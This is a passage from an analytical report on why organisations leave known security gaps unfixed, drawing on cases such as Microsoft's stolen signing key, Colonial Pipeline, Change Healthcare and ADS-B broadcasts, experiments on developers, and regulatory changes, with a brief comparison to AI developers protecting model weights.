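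Disbelief in the threat is the most plausible of the usual explanations, because a small town has little reason to expect an attack by a foreign military organisation. But the attackers chose their targets by the make of the equipment, so a town's size and politics did not protect it. The lack of a requirement to check cybersecurity probably mattered too. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry associations challenged the policy in court, and the agency withdrew it in October, about six weeks before the attack on Aliquippa. Inspectors might not have reached the booster station in time, but someone would have been responsible for asking about its password.

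### Aircraft that broadcast their own position

Air traffic controllers traditionally find aircraft by radar. Under a newer system called ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), an aircraft works out its own position, usually from GPS, and broadcasts it about twice a second, along with its identity and altitude, to receivers on the ground and in other aircraft. ADS-B is more precise than radar, updates more often and works in places where radar stations are impractical.

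The broadcasts have no authentication or encryption. Anyone with a cheap receiver can follow the traffic, which is how many flight-tracking websites work, and someone with a transmitter could broadcast signals for an aircraft that does not exist. Andrei Costin and Aurélien Francillon demonstrated this in a laboratory in 2012.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about these concerns before it made the system compulsory. Its May 2010 rule gave owners until January 2020 to equip aircraft that use most busy airspace. The FAA responded in the rule to people who had raised the security question. It argued that encrypting the broadcasts would needlessly limit their international use, since an aircraft flying from Chicago to Tokyo has to be visible to controllers and other aircraft all the way. It had also assessed the risk and concluded that the broadcasts left aircraft no more exposed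 than before. The transponders that aircraft had used for decades to reply to radar were not encrypted either.

The compatibility argument is strong against encryption, because a receiver without the key could not read the messages. It is weaker against authentication, which could leave the position readable and add a digital signature that only newer receivers would check. But a signature would not fit in one message. The international format has 112 bits, 56 of which carry the position or other data. A common kind of digital signature takes 512 bits, so signing one message would require ten more, on a frequency already crowded near large airports. Signing several messages at once would reduce the load, but controllers would have to wait longer to verify each one. Every country would also need a way to issue keys to its aircraft and check other countries' keys.

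### Radar as the fallback

To avoid relying on the broadcasts alone, the FAA planned to keep a reduced network of the radars that query aircraft transponders, covering high-altitude airspace and the busiest airports. It also planned to keep radars that detect aircraft from reflected radio waves. If an aircraft appears in the broadcasts but not on radar, controllers have reason to suspect a false signal.

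Ground stations can also compare when they receive the same message. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second. If an aircraft reports a position 30 kilometres closer to one station than to another, its signal should reach the nearer station 100 millionths of a second earlier. A transmitter hidden near the airport would usually produce a different gap. With enough stations, the system can calculate where a signal came from.

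These checks protect controllers better than they protect everyone else. They work poorly over oceans, where there is no radar and few ground stations. Pilots who watch nearby traffic on a cockpit display may lack this independent confirmation, although airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that queries other aircraft directly. Keeping the radars also gives up some of the savings that made the new system attractive.

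Authentication would not prevent every false position report. An aircraft that receives fake GPS signals may broadcast the wrong location, and a signature would only confirm which aircraft sent it. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, reported that fake GPS signals were affecting about 1,500 flights a day by August 2024. Radar helps against both forged broadcasts and wrong positions sent by real aircraft, so it may have been the better protection to pay for first.

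The armed forces also objected to the broadcasts, because they reveal where military aircraft are. GAO reported in January 2018 that the Defense Department and the FAA had been identifying such risks since 2008 but had not approved a solution. In 2019 the FAA changed its rule to let aircraft on sensitive government missions turn the broadcasts off. This closed part of the gap without changing the standard, but an aircraft that stops broadcasting is harder for other pilots to see.

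Coordination problems best explain why ADS-B lacks authentication. Disbelief fits less well, because the FAA discussed the threat publicly and paid for a fallback. The ADS-B case is also closer to risk acceptance in the strict sense than the cases of the railways or the controller manufacturers, since the FAA had the power to decide and gave its reasons in a published rule. The FAA allowed ten years for installing the equipment, which suggests that a change to authenticated broadcasts might take about as long once countries agree on a new standard.

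## What breach investigations revealed about management decisions

Companies rarely publish their reasons for accepting known security gaps, as the FAA did for unencrypted aircraft broadcasts, so the best evidence comes from inquiries held after a breach. The fullest recent accounts concern Microsoft, the fuel company Colonial Pipeline and the medical payments firm Change Healthcare.

### Microsoft's old signing key

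In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and about 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how they got in. The board was a panel of officials and private experts that studied major breaches for the US government. Microsoft gave it briefings and written answers.

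When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, the company's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that the email servers accept as proof of identity. The system signs each token with a secret key. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021.

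Companies limit the damage from a stolen key by rotating their keys, or replacing them on a schedule so that old ones stop working. Microsoft had automated rotation for business accounts, but its staff rotated consumer keys by hand and infrequently. They stopped altogether in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft also had no system to alert the responsible teams when a key was getting old. The 2016 key therefore still worked in May 2023, 26 months after its planned retirement.

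Pausing a process that had just contributed to an outage was reasonable, because an outage hurts customers immediately and an old key does no harm until someone steals it. Leaving the process paused for two years with no replacement is harder to defend, and may be a mild case of the normalisation of deviance. The board criticised both the pause and the failure to prioritise automation, but it did not identify who approved the pause or whether that person had considered theft.

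The hackers also needed a weakness that Microsoft did not know about. A consumer key should have opened only consumer accounts, but the email servers accepted it for business and government accounts too. At customers' request, Microsoft had built a service that listed both kinds of key, but it had not adequately updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart. If Microsoft had retired the old key on time, the hackers could not have used it to exploit this flaw. Closing a known gap can therefore protect a firm against weaknesses it has not yet found.

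The board also asked other large cloud providers how they protected their identity systems. Every technical protection it recommended was already in use at one or more of them. Google, for example, had rebuilt its system after a 2009 attack that its analysts link to the same hackers. Where possible, it now records each login credential it issues, so it can reject a forgery even if the signature is valid. Technical difficulty is therefore a weak explanation for Microsoft's gap. But the board relied on these competitors' descriptions of their own systems, and Google made its changes only after hackers had broken into its network.

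Detection depended on what the customer had paid for. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had bought a premium licence that included a detailed log of mailbox access, and its staff had written an alert to watch that log. Few if any other victims had the licence. Microsoft later switched on the extra logging for them, but could not recover records of what the hackers had already done. A seller that charges extra for a basic protection has a reason to leave it out of the standard product. The board said cloud providers should stop charging extra for such logging, and noted that Microsoft had recently stopped.

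The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also cited other failures. In 2021 the same hackers had entered Microsoft's network through the laptop of an engineer from a company Microsoft had recently bought. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation for the theft of the key, soon realised it had no evidence for this, but did not correct the statement until the following March. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

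A finding about culture is less firm than the dates on a key, because investigators who already know the outcome can find errors in any large company. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft* nevertheless calls the board's report a well-earned rebuke and says the board gave Microsoft the benefit of the doubt.

### A login flaw and a Pentagon contract

In June 2024 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published the story of Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft engineer who said he had spent years warning the company about a different login flaw. Harris found it after investigating a 2016 break-in at a technology company. The flaw was in Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a Microsoft product that lets employees log in once to use nearly all their work programs, including those in the cloud.

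AD FS ran on the customer's own server and kept a signing key there. An intruder who took over the server could copy the key, forge tokens and enter the customer's cloud accounts as any employee. The forged tokens left little trace and bypassed multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password.

Microsoft's security response centre declined to act. Its staff argued that an attacker had to break into the customer's server first, and that the server was the "security boundary" that mattered. Harris then went to the managers responsible for the product and proposed telling customers to switch off the single login until Microsoft had a permanent solution.

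According to Harris, a product manager agreed that the flaw was serious but objected to the fix. The manager argued that a public warning would alert attackers, and that switching off the single login would disrupt federal employees' work because they could no longer use their mandatory smart cards to reach the cloud. Switching it off could also hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars and weaken its advantage over Okta, a competitor whose users had to log in twice. Harris recalled the manager calling the choice "a business decision, not a technical one".

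The fear of alerting attackers cannot fully explain the delay. In 2017 the security firm CyberArk published the flaw and showed how to exploit it, but Microsoft still issued no public warning. The smart card problem was real, but a warning would have let each customer decide whether to switch off the single login, as New York City's police department did after Harris explained the risk.

In December 2020 the US government discovered that Russian hackers had broken into many companies and federal agencies, often through tampered updates from the software firm SolarWinds. The hackers had used the AD FS flaw to steal data from the cloud. Microsoft then advised customers to switch off the single login, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. The attack had shown that hackers would use the flaw, while the inconvenience of logging in twice had presumably not changed since 2017. Microsoft began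 offering the permanent replacement in 2022.

Microsoft did not dispute the story. It replied that its assessment had gone through several reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus". It also said that it considers disruption to customers, how easily attackers could use a flaw and what other defences exist. There is some evidence for the consensus Microsoft described. When CyberArk presented the flaw to a private group of about ten security researchers, the others were dismissive. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate that the hackers had used the technique in only 15 percent, or about nine, of the 60 cases the company had identified, although he acknowledged that there were other victims.

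Harris now works for CrowdStrike, a competitor of Microsoft, and the managers he named did not comment. Three former colleagues remembered him complaining at the time that the product group would not fix the flaw. Their accounts make it unlikely that he invented the dispute later, but they do not confirm the managers' reasons. There is broader evidence about the managers' incentives, as several former employees said that pay and promotion depended on releasing new features, particularly in the cloud division, which was trying to catch up with Amazon.

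This fits Anderson's argument about the reward for winning a market early. Harris's former supervisor told ProPublica that customers who choose a cloud product tend to keep it forever. The old consumer key fits the argument less well, since it belonged to a system more than 20 years old. But a company trying to win one market may take engineers away from its older systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board seems to have suspected this, because it recommended that Microsoft consider holding back new features until its security had improved substantially.

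### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, after the email theft but before the board's report. Two months later it disclosed that Russian intelligence hackers had been reading its own corporate email. After the report, chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Bill Gates had given much the same instruction in 2002, and the board concluded that the company had since drifted away from it.

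Changes to pay may have a more lasting effect than a memo. During 2024 Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security and added security to employees' performance reviews. That September it reported that it kept the signing keys for consumer and business accounts in dedicated hardware and rotated them automatically, which would close the gap left by the 2021 pause. These are the company's own statements, but there is also a partly independent view. Rob Joyce, who had served on the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to clear up old technology and improve basic security. These changes will face a harder test when a security fix next threatens a large sale.

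### Colonial Pipeline's forgotten login

Colonial Pipeline carries about 100 million gallons of fuel a day, about 45 percent of what the US East Coast uses. On 7 May 2021, criminals locked its office computers with ransomware, software that scrambles files until the victim pays. Colonial shut down the whole pipeline in case the attackers had also reached the systems that control it, and restarted it five days later. Drivers bought fuel in a panic, and nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out.

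Joseph Blount, the chief executive, testified under oath a month later that the attackers had apparently used an old remote-access profile that required only a password (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). Colonial's other remote logins required a second step. This profile "was not intended to be in use", staff could not see it, and the company's penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, had missed it. WaterISAC (2021), a security information service for water utilities, relayed a press report that the account was dormant and that the attackers had first used it on 29 April. That gave Colonial eight days in which log review might have caught them.

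Blount said that Colonial's directors had never refused money for security. The company had spent more than $200 million on its computer systems over five years, about $40 million a year, and paid its owners $670 million in 2018 alone. Deleting the old login would have cost almost nothing, so cost explains this gap only indirectly, in that a larger security team might have found the login.

Senator Maggie Hassan asked whether Colonial's cost-benefit analyses had included the effect of a cyberattack on consumers or the US economy. "I would not say that we approached it that way," Blount replied, adding that the company had always aimed to run the pipeline safely. His answer is unusually direct evidence of an externality. Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million in bitcoin, and the Justice Department recovered about 85 percent of the coins. Drivers and businesses along the coast bore much of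 the other harm. But even if Colonial had counted that harm in full, it would still have needed to know that the login existed in order to secure it.

Colonial had also postponed a voluntary security review by the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security. Blount blamed the pandemic and an office move. Because the review relied on a questionnaire, he doubted that it would have found the old login.

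### Change Healthcare's unprotected portal

Change Healthcare handles 15 billion medical claims a year, nearly 40 percent of the US total, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned*. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, bought it in late 2022. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive said that criminals used stolen login details on 12 February 2024 to enter a remote-access portal that had no multi-factor authentication. He said they copied data for nine days and then released ransomware.

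UnitedHealth already required multi-factor authentication throughout the company. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reports that Change's experts had been publishing articles on the need for better security in health care. UnitedHealth's managers also had good reason to take the threat seriously, since by Witty's count the company was repelling more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year. Neither a missing requirement nor disbelief in the threat explains this gap well.

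Witty told the House committee that Change was an older company whose technology UnitedHealth was still upgrading. He said this server had lacked the second step "for some reason, which we continue to investigate". According to the Report on Patient Privacy (2024), Senator Mark Warner accused UnitedHealth of knowing about the gap and leaving it open long after the purchase. Hughes (2026) reports in *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* that two groups of shareholders have since sued, alleging that the company ignored security lapses that led to the attack. If the case goes far enough, it may bring out records showing who knew about the lapses.

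UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but Witty could not promise that the thieves had kept no copies of the data. In May 2024 he guessed that they had taken data on "maybe a third" of Americans. The company later put the number at about 190 million, more than half the population. Doctors and hospitals could not collect their payments, and by late April UnitedHealth had provided them with more than $6.5 billion in early payments and interest-free loans. The Senate Finance Committee's chairman said that exclusive contracts had stopped more than a third of providers from switching to a competitor while Change's systems were down (Senate Finance Committee, 2024).

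The attack cost UnitedHealth about $3.1 billion in 2024. Protecting the portal would have cost little, so even a firm that cared only about its own money should have done it. Externalities, the losses that fell on others, are therefore a poor explanation for the gap. More likely, nobody with authority ever weighed the risk of that server.

Other firms face much smaller penalties. *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* (Smalley, 2026) describes a medical transcription business that also lacked multi-factor authentication when hackers took the records of more than 13 million people. The company agreed to pay four states $300,000, or about two cents per person, and will owe another $9.7 million only if it fails to make the reforms it promised.

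### Gaps that managers accepted and gaps that nobody owned

If Harris is right, managers decided to leave the AD FS flaw unfixed. Colonial's old login, by Blount's account, stayed active because nobody was responsible for it.

| Gap | Who knew | Did anyone decide to keep it? | What might have closed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD FS login flaw | Microsoft's security staff and product managers | Yes, by Harris's account | Warning customers; rewarding managers for fixes |
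| 2016 signing key | Staff who stopped rotating keys | In part: they chose to pause, apparently with no end date | Automatic rotation; alerts about old keys |
| Consumer key accepted for business email | Nobody at Microsoft | No | Better testing |
| Colonial's old login | Nobody, by Blount's account | No | A complete list of remote logins; deleting unused ones |
| Change's portal | Disputed | Disputed | Checking an acquired firm's systems before relying on them |

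When managers accept a security gap, the remedy is to change what they stand to gain or lose. A company can make a named executive sign for the risk, as US federal agencies do, or a court can make the company pay for the harm. Neither measure would have directly revealed Colonial's old login, because nobody knew the risk existed. Colonial needed a reliable list of its equipment and accounts. A better list would not have helped Harris, because his managers already had his report.

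When one company buys another, it takes over systems that its own staff did not build, and the people who understood them may leave or lose responsibility for them. This may have happened at Change, and the 2021 intrusion at Microsoft began with an engineer from a company Microsoft had just bought.

A chief executive facing lawsuits has a reason to say a security gap was overlooked, since admitting that managers knew about it could increase the damages. Such testimony therefore probably understates how often managers knowingly accepted gaps.

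### How far Microsoft resembles an AI developer

Hackers have broken into AI companies too, but no public inquiry has examined any of those intrusions in as much detail as the board examined Microsoft's. Of the older cases, Microsoft is also the closest parallel to a frontier AI developer. It sells software in a fast-growing market where its managers fear losing customers for good, and governments depend on its products. Like a developer with its model weights, Microsoft also holds secrets whose theft can undo most of its other protections. One was the stolen signing key, which could open almost any account on its email service.

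After Microsoft cancelled the stolen key on 24 June 2023, the hackers had to go back to sending their victims deceptive emails. An AI developer cannot cancel stolen model weights, so its promise to fix security gaps later is worth much less.

Microsoft could also have copied protections that its competitors were already using, whereas RAND thought in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. AI developers have a stronger selfish reason to guard model weights, which they own, than Microsoft had to guard the stolen emails, which belonged to its customers. AI developers also have fewer 20-year-old systems to maintain, so backward compatibility should hold them back less.

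### Warnings that came to nothing and firms that escaped

Harris's warning may have been less obvious at the time than it looks in hindsight. Former employees said that Microsoft's response centre received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month. At 1,000 a month, his would have been one of about 36,000 over three years, and most of the others presumably never led to a disaster. A fair test would compare his report with others that looked equally serious in 2017, but nobody has published such a comparison. In Harris's favour, two outside firms separately alerted Microsoft to the same flaw.

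Breach investigations also leave out the companies that attackers never broke into. Blount said Colonial's investigators had told the company that forgotten remote logins are not unusual, so many of those other companies may have the same gap. The board's interviews with Microsoft's competitors partly make up for this, because they show what other companies did about the same threat.

Even very large breaches can escape official study. The White House created the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) partly to investigate the SolarWinds attack, but the board never did, as *On the CSRB's Non-Investigation of the SolarWinds Attack* (Schneier on Security, 2024) discusses. Harris's account of the AD FS flaw reached the public through journalists instead. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone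 companies.

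## Experiments and rule changes that tested the causes

Experimenters can change one condition, such as whether a client asks for security, and inspect the finished work instead of relying on what executives say after a breach. Regulators and card companies have run rougher versions of this test by changing the rules for a whole industry.

### Developers who built a login system

Alena Naiakshina, a computer scientist at the University of Bonn, and her colleagues tested what developers do when nobody asks them for security. In their first study, *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), 20 computer science students spent up to a day building the registration page of a social network. The researchers told ten of them to store users' passwords securely and gave the other ten no such instruction.

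A well-designed system puts each password through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse, and stores the result instead of the password. When the user next logs in, the system repeats the calculation and compares the results. Careful developers also add a random value, called a salt, to each password first. Two users with the same password then have different results, and a thief who copies the database has to guess each password separately.

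Seven of the ten students instructed to store passwords securely at least hashed them. None of the ten without that instruction did, and most of them said that the task had not asked for secure storage or that they had not known it was needed. Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem, because five of these ten used Spring, a programming framework that offers secure password storage as an option, and all five could explain hashing but still stored the passwords as plain text. In a pilot study, some students went back and added protection after a survey question reminded them of it. One student who ignored the instruction gave laziness as the reason.

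The researchers later doubled the sample to 40 students. Many of those who had stored passwords insecurely said they would have done better for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers online (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). One suspected a study, so the researchers left him out of the main comparison. *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew they were taking part in research.

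| Participants | Secure without the instruction | Secure with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 40 students | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 42 freelancers who thought the job was real (first submissions) | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| 43 freelancers who knew it was a study | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |

The instruction made a large difference in all three groups, but believing that real users would depend on the code made little difference. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) added 36 developers employed by companies, who did better than the students. The instruction still had a significant effect on them.

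The researchers counted any hashing at all as "secure", which is generous for some of this work. Only 5 of the 21 freelancers with the instruction met industry standards in their first submission. Another five used MD5 without a salt. MD5 is an old hash function that computers can run so quickly that a thief can test huge numbers of guesses. Others used Base64, which only rewrites data in a form that anyone can convert back. Several were sure that their methods were safe. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) also describes developers who store passwords insecurely while believing that they follow best practice.

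A client who asks for security may therefore get something that only looks secure, and needs a way to check it. Better tools also help. Naiakshina found that participants chose stronger settings with Spring than with a framework that required them to build the protection themselves.

### What money and time changed

The researchers also tested the effect of pay in the freelance experiment by offering some people €100 and others €200. Six of 20 first submissions were secure at €100, and 11 of 22 were secure at €200. A difference that large would appear by chance about one time in five even if pay had no effect. The groups were too small to detect anything but a large effect, so the result does not show that pay is irrelevant.

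Price had a clearer effect on whether freelancers took the job. When the offer included a request for secure storage, 11 of 31 accepted at €100 and 14 of 20 at €200. When it included no mention of security, 12 of 18 accepted at €100 and 11 of 14 at €200. Clients with small budgets may therefore struggle to hire anyone if they ask for security, which gives them a reason not to ask.

Securing the passwords took little extra time or money. The researchers asked 18 freelancers who had submitted plain-text passwords to make them secure. The freelancers took a median of just over three hours, and one finished in ten minutes. One asked for another €20. Twelve of the 18 ended up hashing the passwords.

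The researchers set no deadline either. Most freelancers without the instruction still left the passwords exposed, so this kind of gap can occur without schedule pressure from the client. Some mentioned a lack of time, perhaps because they had other jobs waiting.

### Reviewers who were told where to look

Most software companies ask a second developer to review new code before they use it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people, most of them working software engineers, code with two planted flaws. The code wrote users' email addresses and passwords into an error log, and it used MD5.

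Among 33 reviewers with no special instructions, 1 found the first flaw (3 percent) and 7 found the second (21 percent). Among 41 reviewers told to look for security problems, 19 found the first (46 percent) and 25 found the second (61 percent). Two other groups also received a security checklist, which for one group was a short list written specifically for this code. Neither checklist produced a significant further gain.

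For both flaws together, the detection rate rose from about 12 percent without the instruction to 54 percent in the three instructed groups, about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 did not finish it, and those who did may have been unusually patient reviewers.

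The checklists' failure is relevant to officials who judge a system by its list of installed controls. A reviewer who is already looking for security problems may gain little from a checklist. Across the three instructed groups, more than half of the reviewers still missed the first flaw and more than a third missed the second.

These experiments explain how weaknesses get into a product better than they explain why a manager knowingly ships one, because a student who never thinks about password theft has not decided to accept the risk. No experimenter has randomly assigned managers tight or loose launch dates and then counted the known gaps they left open.

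### Whether publicity speeds up patches

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared how quickly software vendors fixed known flaws when the public also knew about them and when only the vendor did. They estimated that disclosure multiplied the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. If disclosure raised a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch from 1 percent to 2.5 percent, for example, the time needed to patch half of such flaws would fall from 69 days to about 27.

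The size of the effect is less certain than its statistical precision suggests, because nobody chose at random which flaws to disclose. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software research, plotted Arora and colleagues' data on flaws from 2001 to 2003, and the simple comparison appeared to contradict the belief that publicity makes vendors fix flaws faster. Both results could be right if researchers report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those quickly without publicity. The group accounted for severity, but disclosed and undisclosed flaws may differ in other ways that their data did not record.

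Publicizing a flaw also alerts attackers to it, which was one objection a Microsoft manager reportedly raised to Andrew Harris's proposed warning. Many researchers therefore give the vendor a fixed period to prepare a patch before they publish. This deadline prevents the vendor from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

Public shaming seems to improve more than patching. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) describes a field experiment in which Tang and Whinston found that publicly ranking organisations with negligent security reduced the negligence. Some organisations that were not on the list also improved.

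Measures that make flaws easier to fix after release can lead vendors to release sooner. In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, a vendor that pays outsiders to report flaws gains less from further testing before launch, so it releases earlier. They limit this prediction to firms that can check reports and install fixes promptly. They also cite a 2006 model in which selling first and fixing later becomes more attractive as the market grows, because a patch costs about as much to write for a thousand customers as for a million. Even so, the monopolist in that model released later, and with fewer bugs, than would have been best for society. An early release with flaws therefore does not always mean that a firm is neglecting the public interest.

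### Payment cards and the 2015 liability shift

American payment cards long relied on a magnetic stripe that gives a shop the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies the stripe can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a different code each time. Chip cards became common in Europe years before they did in the United States, where the issuing bank usually absorbed counterfeit losses, so shops had little reason to buy new terminals.

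In October 2015 the main card networks began making shops bear the loss from a counterfeit card if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could not read the chip. No law required shops to install chip terminals, so a shop could keep its old one and accept the risk.

Visa counted about 392,000 US merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and more than 3 million by the end of 2018. It also reported that counterfeit fraud fell 76 percent over the same period at merchants that had upgraded. This is good evidence that owners close a gap when they have to pay for the losses it causes, as Anderson's comparison of British and American cash machines had suggested. But other factors may also have contributed, since banks were issuing chip cards at the same time and large thefts of card data from retailers had already frightened the industry.

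Much of the fraud moved to remote payments, such as online purchases. The Federal Reserve estimates that fraud on in-person card payments fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so the total went up. Chips don't protect card numbers typed into a website, but they did not cause all of the increase in remote fraud, because online fraud was already growing.

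The change was also hard on some shops that tried to comply. A group of retailers sued the card networks in 2016, saying that they had bought chip terminals but were still paying for fraud while they waited for the industry to certify the equipment. Petrol stations, whose pumps are expensive to refit, got repeated extensions until April 2021.

### Security conditions for new medical devices

Late in 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power over the cybersecurity of medical devices. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* explains that since 29 March 2023, companies seeking approval for a new device that can connect to the internet have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of all the device's software. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the FDA agreed that until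 October 2023 it would not immediately refuse applications for missing security details.

This rule applies when a company is seeking permission to sell a device, so it should be hard to ignore. But no published study appears to compare the number or severity of weaknesses in devices approved before and after it. Counting attacks would not show whether the rule worked, either. FedScoop quotes GAO's finding that, according to the health department, the available data on hospital incidents do not show that attackers commonly get in through device vulnerabilities. If few attackers used these weaknesses before 2023, a low number of attacks afterwards would be weak evidence of the rule's effect.

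GAO also noted that the law does not apply retroactively. Hospitals keep expensive equipment for many years, so a scanner approved in 2022 may stay on the network long after the rule took effect. Exempting old devices lets hospitals keep machines that patients need, but it leaves the hardest retrofits undone.

The rule has probably slowed some approvals. MedDeviceGuide (2026), a trade website, puts the delay at 8 to 12 weeks when the FDA asks a company for more security information. The FDA does not appear to publish its own figure. Companies have also had to keep up with new FDA guidance in 2023, 2025 and 2026, although the last revision made only minor changes, according to DLA Piper (2026). Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the guidance's recommendations are not binding, unlike the law they interpret.

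A company can submit a good application and then, after approval, not follow the process it described. One check on this is the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover money from suppliers that deceive it. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) warns manufacturers that security deficiencies now expose them to claims under the act. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses. It did not admit the allegations.

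### Default passwords and the European rules

Britain has banned shared default passwords, the weakness that let attackers into the Aliquippa water controller, but only in consumer products. Since 29 April 2024, a connected product such as a camera or a smart speaker must come with a unique password or make the buyer set one. The manufacturer must also say how to report a security flaw and how long it will provide updates. The largest fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

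The same three measures had been in a voluntary code since 2018, and the government legislated because too many manufacturers ignored it. This suggests that a request without a penalty was not enough. It is harder to tell whether the penalty has worked, because no one appears to have published counts of products with shared default passwords, or of break-ins through them, from before and after the ban.

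The law leaves out products people already own, along with most laptops and desktop computers. Each manufacturer declares its own compliance in a statement that accompanies the product, and the regulator cannot test every model. Still, a default password is easier to check than most weaknesses. An inspector can buy two cameras and compare their passwords, whereas judging how a company stores passwords on its servers requires access to its code.

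The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, including many industrial products. It takes effect in stages.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are actively using, with a first warning within 24 hours |
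| 11 December 2027 | Products must meet the main security requirements before sale |

From the last of these dates, a manufacturer may not put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. This is the closest any of these laws comes to forbidding shipping with a known gap. The rule could give manufacturers a reason to avoid looking for flaws, so the act also requires them to assess the risks and test their products regularly.

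The act's main requirements have not taken effect, so nobody can measure their impact yet. Products sold before December 2027 will be exempt unless the manufacturer substantially changes them. Identical spare parts for older equipment are also exempt, so a factory can repair an old machine without redesigning it. The act excludes medical devices and cars, because other European rules cover them, and it also excludes military products.

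### When Microsoft stopped work on Windows

In February 2002 Microsoft halted development of Windows so its engineers could look for security flaws. The Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through its server software the previous year, and the research firm Gartner had advised badly hit companies to consider switching to competing web servers. More than 8,500 engineers took security training and then reviewed the code. In July Bill Gates told customers that the company had planned for 30 days, but the work took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million.

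Two Microsoft security managers, Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, later compared the number of serious security bulletins in equal periods after release. Windows 2000 had 62, and Windows Server 2003, the first server version to benefit from the halt, had 24. These numbers come from the company and cannot isolate the effect of the extra time, because Microsoft had also trained its staff and switched off many features by default, leaving fewer for attackers to target. The review also missed a flaw carried over into the new version, which the Blaster worm used in August 2003.

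Microsoft risked less by delaying than most firms would have. It already dominated the market for desktop operating systems, so customers who disliked waiting had few alternatives. Its decision to stop work fits Anderson's prediction that firms take security more seriously once they have won their market. But customers had also begun to complain about security, so the consequences of both delay and insecurity had changed by then.

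### Which causes have support

Of the usual explanations, missing requirements have the strongest causal support. The password and code-review experiments assigned participants at random, which rules out most alternative explanations, and they found the effect in students, freelancers and company employees. The effect is unlikely to be as large in a weapon programme, where writing a requirement is only the first of many steps, but its direction is hard to doubt.

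The evidence that owners respond when a gap could lose them money or damage their reputation is less controlled, but it comes from real firms that knew about their weaknesses. After card networks shifted fraud losses to shops, the shops bought chip terminals. Public disclosure of flaws made delay more embarrassing, and vendors seem to have patched faster. These results support the externality explanation, although a firm that closes one gap to avoid a penalty may leave the next one open.

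The evidence for cost as a cause is weaker and comes mainly from the freelancers who turned down the lower-paid job when it included security. There is some evidence for ease of use, because developers did better with tools that had protection built in, but it covers the people who build a system, not the soldiers or plant operators who use it. Nobody has tested disbelief in the threat on its own, since a public warning may change both what managers believe and what they stand to lose.

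There is almost no direct evidence that schedule pressure causes security gaps, though it is the most familiar explanation. The freelancers left passwords exposed without a deadline, and Microsoft changed too many things at once for its halt to show the effect of time alone. A deadline could still be a powerful cause in a company racing to launch, but there is no experiment that shows this.

Backward compatibility has also not been tested as a cause, but for a different reason. The medical, British and European rules all exempt most equipment already in use, so none of them can show what would happen if owners had to replace it.

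## How well AI developers protect their models

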